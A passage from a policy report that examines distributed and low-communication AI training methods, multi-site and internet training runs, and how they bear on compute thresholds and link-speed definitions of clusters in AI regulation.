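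Going from one replica to eight multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, or about 1.024. Offsetting this increase requires a model about 1.28 times larger. Because the experiments used 20 tokens of training data per parameter, the data must grow by the same factor, so compute grows by a factor of 1.28², or about 1.6.

The formula uses the same penalty at every model size, but the measured penalty shrinks as models grow. The same calculation with the measured losses gives a factor of about 2.2 for the smallest model, 1.5 at 550 million parameters and 1.35 at 2.4 billion. If the baseline is ordinary training rather than DiLoCo with one replica, the factor at 2.4 billion is about 1.25. Epoch AI's figure is therefore reasonable, though perhaps a little high for larger models.

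Whether the penalty keeps shrinking is less certain. Charles and colleagues present DiLoCo as improving relative to ordinary training as models grow, and it does up to 2.4 billion parameters. But the four-replica runs trail ordinary training by the same 0.006 at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters. The researchers also fitted a separate curve to each method, and these curves imply that four replicas should overtake ordinary training at a few billion parameters, yet the four-replica run was still behind at 10 billion. Imperfect settings may explain this, since the researchers did not tune the two largest models directly. They report no eight-replica runs above 2.4 billion parameters.

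Raising H also costs something. In tests with H up to 300, loss rose as synchronisation became rarer, though less so for larger models.

An extra third to two thirds of compute would be expensive, but hardly prohibitive, for a developer who wants to keep eight sites below a site threshold. But the extra operations would count towards a run threshold, so the developer would reach 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP with a weaker model than ordinary training would produce.

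### Decoupled DiLoCo

The earlier methods require all replicas to keep pace, so if one site fails, the others eventually stop and wait. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They call each replica a learner and connect the learners through a central program, the syncer. The syncer needs no AI chips because it only stores and combines parameters.

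A learner trains continuously and reports its progress to the syncer after each step. In the main experiments, the model has 24 fragments, and the syncer updates one of them at every step:

1. It waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum is one.
2. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that more learners can contribute.
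3. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported, and gives more weight to those that have processed more data.
4. It combines the contributions, applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment back to all the learners.

The extra wait in the second step improved results in a test with chips of different speeds. A model of 2 billion parameters scored 54.4% on text tasks when the syncer waited for all eight learners. With a quorum of one and no extra wait, it scored 51.4%. Adding the wait raised the score to 55.3% without making any learner stop.

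A learner that drops out can rejoin by copying the current parameters from another learner. A new site can join in the same way, so the sites in a run can change from day to day. In one test, researchers expanded a run from 4 to 16 learners whenever extra chips were available, as they might be at night. Training took 38% less time for the same total compute, with no loss of quality.

### Simulated and real results

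Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, presents the main results together, but they come from different kinds of evidence.

| Result | Kind of evidence | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 Gbit/s instead of 198 Gbit/s | Simulation | Link speed needed for eight data centres |
| 88% useful training time instead of 27% | Simulation | Runs on 1.2 million chips with frequent failures |
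| 64.1% accuracy instead of 64.4% | Real training | Average test scores of Gemma 4 models |
| 12 billion parameters across four US regions on 2 to 5 Gbit/s | Real run | Training speed with learners far apart and close together |

The bandwidth figures seem to come from the paper's simulation of a model with 5 billion parameters and 4-bit updates, not from measurements of the run across four regions.

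The failure figures are based on an assumed rate of one failure per chip per year, or one about every 26 seconds across 1.2 million chips. The 27% is for ordinary training that has to stop whenever a chip fails. Developers already have software that lets a run continue on the remaining chips, and with it the figure in the paper's simulation is 58%. Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage over current practice is therefore smaller than it appears in the post's chart, though still large.

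The paper's accuracy figures come from real training. Eight learners roughly matched ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and for mixture-of-experts models, which, like DeepSeek-V3, use only some of their parameters for each token. Sixteen learners did slightly worse in a test at 2 billion parameters. Compressing updates to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32%, so this form of compression probably can't shrink updates much further.

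The scores differed more after the models were trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. The 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored about three points lower than the conventionally trained one on a test of knowledge and almost twelve points higher on school mathematics. The paper also cites a contrary result from Acker and colleagues, who found in 2025 that their own variant of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training.

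For the run across four regions, Google placed eight learners in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. At 16 bits per parameter, a full copy of the model is 192 billion bits, which would take 38 to 96 seconds to send at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, while one of 24 equal fragments would take 2 to 4 seconds. The exchanges fitted within the time the learners spent computing, so training was about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre. The run is direct evidence that distance and a slow link need not delay training at this size. The paper describes the run's speed, and the accuracy figures above come from other models.

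According to Douillard's post, the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training. The comparison is with training that synchronises at every step over the same slow links. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer who planned to synchronise that often would arrange for more bandwidth in advance.

These experiments are still far from frontier scale. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token, so the paper's 5-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP each. The EU threshold is more than 300 times higher, even though these models provide the largest direct comparison of quality in these papers.

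### Why developers would use it anyway

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper is mostly about hardware failures. In a large run, some chip is always breaking down, so confining the damage to one learner saves money even inside a single data centre. The method also lets developers combine older and newer chips in one run, or use idle capacity elsewhere. Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches, so more chips can share the work and finish sooner, even when the links are fast.

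These reasons are unrelated to regulation, so large developers may adopt the software and learn to use it well even if they never want to stay below a site threshold. A regulator that found a company using it would have little reason to suspect evasion. A company that later wanted to divide its hardware into smaller sites would already have a tested way to train on them.

### What is left of link speed as a boundary

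The definitions of a computing cluster in the previous section used link speeds of 100, 300 and 25 Gbit/s. The 100-billion-parameter example shows which methods those numbers would catch at two sites:

| Method | Link speed needed |
|---|---|
| Synchronisation at every step, entirely overlapped with computing | 160 Gbit/s |
| Plain DiLoCo, H = 100, 16-bit updates, chips busy 95% of the time | 30 Gbit/s |
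| The same with 4-bit updates | 8 Gbit/s |
| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 100, 4-bit updates | About 1 Gbit/s |

Even ordinary training would stay below the 2024 proposal's 300 Gbit/s in this case, although a larger model or shorter steps would change that. Plain DiLoCo with 16-bit updates is just above the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s. Streaming DiLoCo is far below all three numbers. With the same fragments and 10-second steps, it would need 25 Gbit/s only for a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, which would probably have longer steps.

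Lowering the bandwidth limit wouldn't help much. According to Douillard's post, existing internet connections between data centres can provide roughly 2 to 5 Gbit/s, so a limit low enough to cover Streaming DiLoCo would group unrelated data centres together. A limit of about 1 Gbit/s would start to include well-connected offices.

The result of a link-speed test also depends on whether it measures a link's capacity or its traffic. If two sites that synchronise only once an hour already have a 400 Gbit/s connection for other purposes, they would count as one cluster under a capacity test but not under a traffic test.

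Regulators can still use link speed to identify linked large sites, but they can't reliably use it to group loosely connected data centres. The draft treaty's test of shared workloads suits those data centres better. It would cover Google's four regions, provided the regulator knew that they were training the same model.

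## Training runs carried out across several sites

Most of the evidence about larger runs comes from models that companies and volunteer networks have trained for their own purposes. These runs show what people have managed to do and with what hardware, but they have no matched controls, so we can't tell from them how much quality is lost by spreading a run across sites. Large developers describe their multi-site runs in a sentence or two, while the much smaller groups that train over the internet publish link speeds, timings and test scores.

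### Google's Gemini models

Google has stated more plainly than its competitors that it trains single models across data centres. Its technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes how it trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first-generation Gemini models, on its own TPU chips in multiple data centres, an arrangement of linked large sites. Google grouped the chips into pods of 4,096, each with its own fast internal network. It split the model only within a pod and used data parallelism between pods, keeping all replicas synchronised.

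A later generation used the same approach with bigger pods. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously on several pods of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres, with a "goodput" of 93%. Goodput is the share of normal training speed that remains after the time lost to failures and recovery. For Gemini 1.0, at a smaller scale, the figure was 97%. A slow link between sites would lower the normal speed itself, so the missing 7% does not show how much distance slowed the training.

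Neither document gives the distance between the data centres. The Gemini report states only that Google's network had enough bandwidth and low enough latency for synchronous training. That description would fit data centres on one campus or in different states.

One of the Gemini 2.5 pods has a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so a site would need about 25 of them to reach the executive order's site threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. Yet two such pods, running at 30% of peak speed for 100 days, could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold for a model. Jouppi and colleagues don't say how many pods each data centre contributed, so an outsider can't tell whether any of the sites would have been large enough to require reporting. A site with Google's newer Ironwood chips would need only five pods to pass 10^20 FLOP/s.

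### GPT-4.5

There is little public evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several sites, although Kryś and colleagues use it as an example of training across physically distant hardware. In *Introducing GPT-4.5*, OpenAI states only that it trained the model on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers.

In a podcast about the run, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company had to train on several, according to *GPT 4.5*, a commentator's annotated notes on the recording. A cluster is a group of machines on one fast network, and a single campus can hold more than one, so his remark does not show whether the clusters were in different buildings or different states.

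Tootoonchian also said that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what OpenAI's earlier system could keep running, and that the next tenfold increase would require fault tolerance. Decoupled DiLoCo also addresses fault tolerance.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has described the network between its sites in much more detail than any training run on it. Its article *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* covers two data centres built to a design called Fairwater. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025 and has a dedicated connection to the first site, in Wisconsin. Microsoft doesn't state the distance, but on a map the sites are about 1,100 km apart in a straight line, which adds little delay to data sent between them.

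Microsoft's design allows for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips at each site. *Infinite scale* describes racks of up to 72 chips and a network that joins all the racks at a site into one cluster, with 800 Gbit/s between chips. A separate optical network, the AI WAN, connects the sites to one another and to Microsoft's older supercomputers. The company added more than 120,000 miles of fibre in a year. It also reused fibre it had bought years earlier, so someone who looked only for new construction would miss part of the network.

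Neither article gives the capacity of the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta, which a regulator would need to know to apply a link-speed test like the one in the 2024 proposal. A link built for synchronous training at this scale would very probably exceed 300 Gbit/s, since a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 required 687 Gbit/s in Google's simulation.

Microsoft lists OpenAI, its own AI Superintelligence Team and its Copilot products among the users of the network. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, says a whole network of sites supports "one complex job". But both of Microsoft's articles also describe a flexible pool of machines for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. Sites can do all of this work, and exchange a great deal of data, without any single pretraining run spanning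 them. Microsoft names no model that it trained across both sites. When it published the articles in November 2025, the Wisconsin site was not due to begin production until 2026, so they are best read as descriptions of the network's intended use.

Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, says of training across multiple regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", because others have not reached Microsoft's scale. If he is right, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already trained on Microsoft's machines, probably did not span distant regions, and Google's "multiple data centers" may have been fairly close together. But he made the remark in promotional material, and he may not know how Google arranges its runs.

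| Case | Has the company said that it linked the sites? | Has it described one training run across them? | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Yes | Yes, in several data centres | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 | Yes | Yes, in several data centres | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5 | Several clusters; sites not stated | Yes, on several clusters | Not stated |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin and Atlanta | Yes | Only as a purpose; no model named | About 1,100 km on the map |

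Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the useful training speed of the Fairwater site in Atlanta at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, assuming 8-bit numbers and 30% of peak. Its peak would then be 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits or 5 × 10^20 at 16 bits, at least five times the executive order's threshold of 10^20. At the useful speed, Atlanta alone could perform 10^26 operations in under four days. A register using that threshold would list Atlanta and an equally large site in Wisconsin as separate entries.

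All of these cases involve fast private networks. Google's experiment training a fairly small model across four regions is the only run by a large developer described so far in which ordinary links were enough. Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, expects the method to supplement the huge clusters that train frontier models, not replace them.

### INTELLECT-1

Groups that train over the internet use borrowed machines and whatever connections those machines have. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day training run across up to eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia. Thirty companies and individuals contributed hardware, and up to 14 nodes, each with eight H100s, ran at once. The maximum speeds of the links between nodes ranged from 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s. Prime Intellect used DiLoCo with 8-bit updates, and each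 node trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, before synchronising.

| Location of the nodes | Median time to synchronise | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

The shares agree with the simple formula for synchronisation in the first section. For example, 38 minutes of work and nearly 8 minutes of waiting give 83%. Latency explains almost none of the difference between the rows. The intercontinental connections were slower and much less steady, and the private-network software that joined the nodes became a bottleneck on those routes.

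The run also had trouble when several nodes left at once. After losing four of twelve, Prime Intellect resumed training from a saved copy of the model. Adding nodes was easier, but the others had to pause for 30 to 60 minutes while each new one downloaded the current model.

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge where guessing gives about 25%, it scored 37.5%. Two models that Meta trained conventionally on the same number of tokens scored 35.1% (7 billion parameters) and 46.9% (13 billion). On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, INTELLECT-1 scored 72%, below both of Meta's models. The model was usable but not impressive for its size. Epoch AI estimates that its overall ability was similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with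 a similar amount of compute at around the same time.

### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reported training a model of 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, and described this as the largest collaborative run over the internet so far. By the usual estimate, it took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20.

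Much of the progress since INTELLECT-1 lies in compression. The method, SparseLoCo, is a relative of DiLoCo with rounds of 30 inner steps, which take about 20 minutes. At the end of a round:

1. Each participant adds to its update whatever it left out of earlier ones.
2. It divides the numbers into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest in each block.
3. It sends those 64, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, and stores the rest for later rounds.
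4. All participants download the selected updates and average them.

Google's researchers had found that sending only some of the numbers in an update harmed training. SparseLoCo also sends only part of each update, but it saves the unsent part, which can then be sent in the next round. It sends 146 times less data than it would with a 32-bit number for every parameter, so an update for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes.

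Synchronisation took 70 seconds per round on average, so participants spent 94.5% of the time computing, more than in INTELLECT-1 even though the model was seven times larger. Lidin and colleagues report this for nodes limited to 0.5 Gbit/s for downloads and 0.11 Gbit/s for uploads. Those limits seem too low for the size of the updates, since downloading 20 of them at 0.5 Gbit/s would take about ten minutes. Doing it in 70 seconds requires more than 4 Gbit/s. Perhaps the limits applied to each chip rather than to each participant's whole machine. For any one participant, even the higher speed is well under the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s.

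The organisers used a program called a validator to test whether each participant's update lowered the model's error on sample data. The validator chose which updates to include, and a blockchain handled coordination and rewards. The run was open to strangers, but it still depended on some identifiable companies, including Cloudflare, whose commercial storage service, R2, carried the updates.

Covenant-72B's test scores are close to those of two conventionally trained models of similar size:

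| Test | Covenant-72B, 1.1 trillion tokens | K2, 65 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | LLaMA-2-70B, 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

The scores are good evidence that training over the internet can produce a sound model of this size, but weaker evidence that the method does not reduce performance. Lidin and colleagues attribute their model's lower scores mainly to differences in data and training recipe, and those differences could also explain its higher scores. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 puts Covenant-72B far behind the frontier. After further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B did better than both LLaMA-2 and K2 on one mathematics test and much worse than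 K2 on another.

A large training run does not guarantee a capable model. Lidin and colleagues also tested a checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research was training over the internet. After 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

### Pluralis-8B and consumer hardware

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both used data parallelism between participants, so each participant needed room for a full copy of the model. Kryś and colleagues considered it an open question whether low-communication methods could also work with the model's layers split between sites. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer. In May and June 2026, the company Pluralis Research trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, largely on consumer graphics cards. The model was split into seven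 stages, and no machine held more than one.

Because the model's layers are split into stages, machines in neighbouring stages must exchange intermediate results in both directions for every batch. Normally that would be 5,120 numbers for each token. Pluralis built the model so that these numbers always lie in a small fixed subspace, so a machine can send about 51 coordinates and the next one can reconstruct all 5,120 numbers exactly. This makes the model more constrained than an ordinary one with the same layout.

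Several machines worked on each stage, and their copies of its parameters had to stay similar. Every 20 steps, the machines averaged a random 5% of these parameters in the background. Exchanging 5% instead of all of them reduces the data sent for one layer of the model from about 10 gigabits to 0.5. On a 200 Mbit/s home connection, that takes 2.5 seconds instead of 50.

Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part in Pluralis's run, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times in total. The error during training stayed close to that of a conventional reference run, and Pluralis got 63% as much training out of each unit of computing capacity as a conventional H100 cluster would have. The run used 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifteenth of the total for Covenant-72B, which is older, and it matters because of the kind of hardware it used.

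Pluralis admitted at most 60 volunteers at a time and kept 44 machines of its own in the network, including every machine for the first and last stages. A central service controlled who could join, assigned each newcomer to a stage, and could exclude anyone by not renewing their credentials. A regulator would therefore have had a company to deal with, even though most of the contributed machines belonged to other people.

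### What the internet runs mean for thresholds

All three runs are far below the thresholds now in force. Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much training compute to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 210 times as much to reach California's 10^26. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have required approval for each run, because each used more than 10^22 FLOP.

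They also show that whether a participant exceeds the draft's hardware limit of 16 H100-equivalents depends heavily on the type of machine. An INTELLECT-1 node, with eight H100s, is at half the limit. A Covenant-72B participant with eight B200s would just exceed it, at roughly 18 H100-equivalents, since a B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100. The individual machines in the Pluralis run were far below the limit, and the published efficiency figures imply that its entire network amounted to only about 40 H100-equivalents at any one time. The draft's test for shared workloads would cover each of the three networks as a whole.

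### How fast internet training is growing

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the compute used in the largest internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier models. But the internet runs started from a very small base and still used about a thousandth of the compute of models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

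Epoch AI doubts that they will continue, mainly because volunteers and small companies would have to assemble so much hardware. It considers the engineering feasible. Its two reference points for the hardware are far apart:

- Folding@home, at its peak speed, could in principle perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.
- The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion. The same money could pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

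From these, Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that the current pace of growth could last another three to six years. These two estimates are not quite consistent. At the current pace of 20 times a year, runs would grow 50 times larger in about 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in less than three. Either growth slows or it reaches its limit sooner than Epoch AI suggests, and both make it less likely that internet training will catch up.

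The largest run since then also fell short of the trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and was published about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 finished training. That is growth of roughly 5 times a year, the same as at the frontier, so at that rate the gap would not close. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but the figure of 20 times a year depends heavily on the tiny projects of 2020.

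The current hardware gap may also be wider than Epoch AI's figures imply. Epoch AI puts the useful speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 of the speed of Microsoft's Atlanta site. But with the settings that Lidin and colleagues publish, 20 participants process about 236 million tokens in each 1,270-second round. That works out at about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than 1/3,500 of Atlanta's speed.

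Training runs over the internet are therefore a distant concern for a rule aimed at frontier models, but they matter much more for a rule with a low, fixed threshold. A network that grows even fivefold a year would pass the draft treaty's absolute limit of 10^24 FLOP within about half a year of Covenant-72B, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within two years.

### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the hardest stage to spread out, because the replicas have to keep exchanging updates. Developers now also put a great deal of compute into reinforcement learning, which teaches a finished language model to solve problems better. One round usually has these steps:

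1. The model writes several answers to each of many problems.
2. A program scores the answers, for example by comparing a result with the known solution or by running the code that the model wrote.
3. The training program adjusts the parameters so that answers like the better ones become more likely.
4. The machines that write answers receive the new parameters, and the next round begins.

Most of the work is in the first step, and the machines doing it don't need to communicate with one another. Each one downloads the model, generates text and sends the text back. The text is tiny compared with a gradient. A batch of 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens each is about 160 megabytes at four bytes per token. The model download is much larger, but machines can keep generating text with an older version until the new one arrives.

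*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which volunteers' machines around the world wrote the answers and a trusted central cluster made all the changes to the parameters. Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, a model of 32 billion parameters that was already good at reasoning. Sending each new 62-gigabyte version of the model to all the volunteers took 14 minutes on average, at about 0.6 Gbit/s. The central cluster needed about 22 minutes for its part of each round, and the volunteers could use a model up to two rounds old, so the cluster rarely had to wait. In smaller tests, a delay of up to four rounds did no visible harm.

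Because a volunteer could cheat by using a smaller model or inventing results, each machine also submitted a compact record of its internal calculations. Validators could check these records up to 100 times faster than the machine had produced the text, and they checked only a random sample.

The volunteers did about four times as much computing as the central cluster. Prime Intellect expects their share to grow, because on harder problems a model has to write many failed answers for each useful one. However, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose only from 76.6% to 78.8%, and on a programming test from 66.1% to 67.8%, while its ability to follow instructions fell slightly. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. INTELLECT-2 shows that the logistics work, but it is weak evidence of how far a model can improve this way.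 Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

This division of labour creates a different problem for a site threshold than replicas that synchronise do. About four fifths of the compute in INTELLECT-2 was used outside the site that updated the model. A developer could keep a modest cluster for the updates and rent capacity at many other sites to write answers, which would look much like answering customers' queries. No fast link would connect those sites, so a link-speed test would treat them as separate. A run threshold would capture the full size of such a run only if it counted the compute used to write answers.

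## Calculations of what it costs to spread a run

Nobody has published an account of a frontier-scale run that a developer split to stay under a site threshold, so estimates of what this would cost come from calculations. How much splitting a rule forces depends on the threshold, the size of the run and how long the developer is willing to wait:

number of sites = training compute ÷ (site threshold × utilisation × length of the run in seconds)

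The table applies the formula to a 100-day run at 40% utilisation, which is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The figures were calculated for this report and exclude any loss from splitting the run.

| Training compute | Peak speed needed | Sites under a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s | Sites under 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | Sites under 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
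| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 1 | 3 | About 180 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 1 | 29 | About 1,800 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.45 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 2 | 145 | About 9,000 |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.45 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 15 | About 1,450 | About 90,000 |

The run in the third row is roughly the size of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI described in October 2025 as the largest run to date. Under the executive order's threshold, a developer would have had to divide that run between two sites or spend 145 days on it at a single site just below the threshold. Using a single site isn't practical under the lowest threshold, because 16 H100s would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations.

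Other assumptions change the counts but not the overall conclusion. At 30% utilisation, a developer needs a third more capacity. If the rule measures capacity at 16 bits and the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, the counts fall by about half.

If the sites synchronise rarely, each extra replica also makes training less efficient, so the developer needs more compute, and therefore more sites, to reach the same quality. Epoch AI estimates that training with eight replicas takes 1.5 times the compute. It extrapolates this to about 6 times at 10,000 replicas, but calls the extrapolation naive. On that trend, matching an ordinary run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 11,000 sites of 16 H100s, rather than the 1,800 needed if no efficiency were lost. Two large sites hardly face this problem, because two replicas did as well as ordinary training in the larger of Google's tests. Fifteen sites could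 avoid it by paying for enough bandwidth to synchronise at every step.

### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt network

Epoch AI examined what such bandwidth costs in a design for a set of linked large sites, drawn up in response to the shortage of electricity. Grid companies build power stations for peak demand, so many stand idle for most of the year. Epoch AI found 23 gas plants in the eastern United States with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. Its design puts a data centre beside each plant and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of fibre. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could supply that much power, but uses them to show how much might be available in the region.

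Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, enough for about 51,000 racks of 72 Nvidia chips, with a peak speed of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 8 bits. At 30% utilisation, they could perform 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI supposes that the developer uses all of this compute to pretrain one mixture-of-experts model on 2,000 trillion tokens. The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. This is meant as a stress test, because a real developer would probably put much of the compute into reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to spread out.

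The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a certain point, the critical batch size, extra data adds little. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments to a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of this size.
2. Dividing 2,000 trillion tokens by 1.1 billion gives about 1.8 million training steps. To finish in 100 days, each step must take no more than about 4.8 seconds.
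3. If synchronisation is to add at most 5% to the length of the run, it must take less than about 250 milliseconds, even if the chips sit idle while it happens.
4. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fibre. The switches at 23 sites add less than a millisecond.
5. The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A link of 6 petabits per second sends this in about 190 milliseconds.

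With the latency added, each synchronisation takes about 220 milliseconds, so the run would last at most five days longer than in one place. A link of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. It is nevertheless a small part of the budget:

| Part of the network | Basis of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Burying the cable | About $53,000 per km | $256 million |
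| Fibre and casing | About $6,700 per km, for 120 pairs of fibres | $32 million |
| Switches | About 240 per site, at about $21,600 each | $120 million |
| Total | | About $410 million |

Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion, and the racks another $150 billion. The network would therefore add less than half a percent to the construction cost, and a smaller percentage to the cost of the whole project.

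The estimate excludes optical transceivers, which convert signals between electricity and light. At 800 Gbit/s per channel, each end of each link would need about 7,500 of them, or about 345,000 around the ring. If each cost $10,000, an illustrative figure, they would add about $3.5 billion and make the network more than nine times as expensive. That would still be under 2% of the combined cost of the buildings and racks. Epoch AI also excludes the amplifiers that keep a signal strong over long distances, which it says would cost no more than $5 million. This looks low for 120 pairs of fibres, but even fifty times that amount would not change the conclusion.

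Burying the cable accounts for more than 60% of Epoch AI's cost estimate, but a company might not have to bury much of it. Kryś and colleagues point to the large amount of unused "dark fibre" already in the ground across the United States, which big cloud companies could use to train over much longer distances.

### How much depends on the batch

The 5% figure is less certain than the budget because it depends on the extrapolated batch size. The largest batch in DeepSeek-V3's training was 63 million tokens, about a seventeenth of what Epoch AI assumes here. If the model can only use a smaller batch efficiently, the run needs more steps, each step must be shorter, and a 220-millisecond synchronisation takes up a larger share of each step.

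Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, predicted that runs larger than about 2 × 10^28 FLOP could not use their chips efficiently if they had to finish in three months. This limit applies even inside a single data centre. Larger runs divide the work among more chips, and when the pieces become small enough, moving data takes longer than calculating. The ten-gigawatt run is about two and a half times that limit, but the comparison is rough because the earlier analysis dealt with models that use all their parameters for every token.

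Larger batches raise the limit. In the same analysis, Epoch AI quotes a formula from Zhang and colleagues for how the critical batch grows with the dataset, and finds that it would raise the limit to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. The formula can also be used to check the 2025 design. For 2,000 trillion tokens, it gives a batch of about 280 million tokens, a quarter of the design's batch. Each step would then last about 1.2 seconds, and synchronisation would add about 18% to the run instead of 5%.

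An extra 18 days would be inconvenient but would not make the project impossible. The figure also assumes that no communication overlaps with computing, but developers already overlap much of it. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia tested a similar strategy in May 2025, when it trained a model of 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

### The smallest site is above the threshold

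The smallest data centre in the design would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 1,530 racks. At 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s per rack, its peak speed would be 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8 bits, or a little under 3 × 10^20 at 16 bits. Either way, it would exceed the executive order's threshold on its own, as would each of the other 22. A register would have 23 separate entries for a system about 180 times the threshold.

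A developer that wanted to keep this run off the register would need at least 184 sites of no more than about 54 megawatts each. Unlike the sites in the original design, these would run short of bandwidth. Each site must send and receive the whole gradient whatever its size, which takes 12 petabits per second for its two neighbours in the ring, and the racks at a site just under the threshold could manage only about 8. Special network equipment that combines gradients outside the racks could halve the requirement to 6, which would leave a small margin. The old threshold would therefore have hampered a developer trying to hide a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is far larger than anything yet trained, but a run a hundred times smaller would have needed only two sites to stay off the register.

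Epoch AI sees little reason to build such small sites. It mentions using a thousand or more only in a footnote, and says the benefits would be minimal, except perhaps for hiding the sites.

### Why companies would rather build one campus

Even if the network is cheap, developers have reasons to prefer a single campus. Every long link adds a point of failure, and the software for scheduling work and saving copies of the model becomes more complicated. Each site needs its own permits, skilled workers and materials, and a cable that crosses state lines needs separate permits. Epoch AI also regards a single campus as safer if training techniques change, because any method that works across distant sites also works within one site, while a future method that needs constant communication might work only within one.

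Companies have planned accordingly. Epoch AI's example is a data centre under construction in Wyoming, which its developer, Crusoe, says could grow from 1.8 to 10 gigawatts.

Electricity supply, however, favours spreading a run across several sites. Requests for grid connections above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build expensive transmission lines for one customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than expected. Several smaller sites in different regions spread that risk and can use existing capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they agreed to cut their consumption for the equivalent of 22 hours a year.

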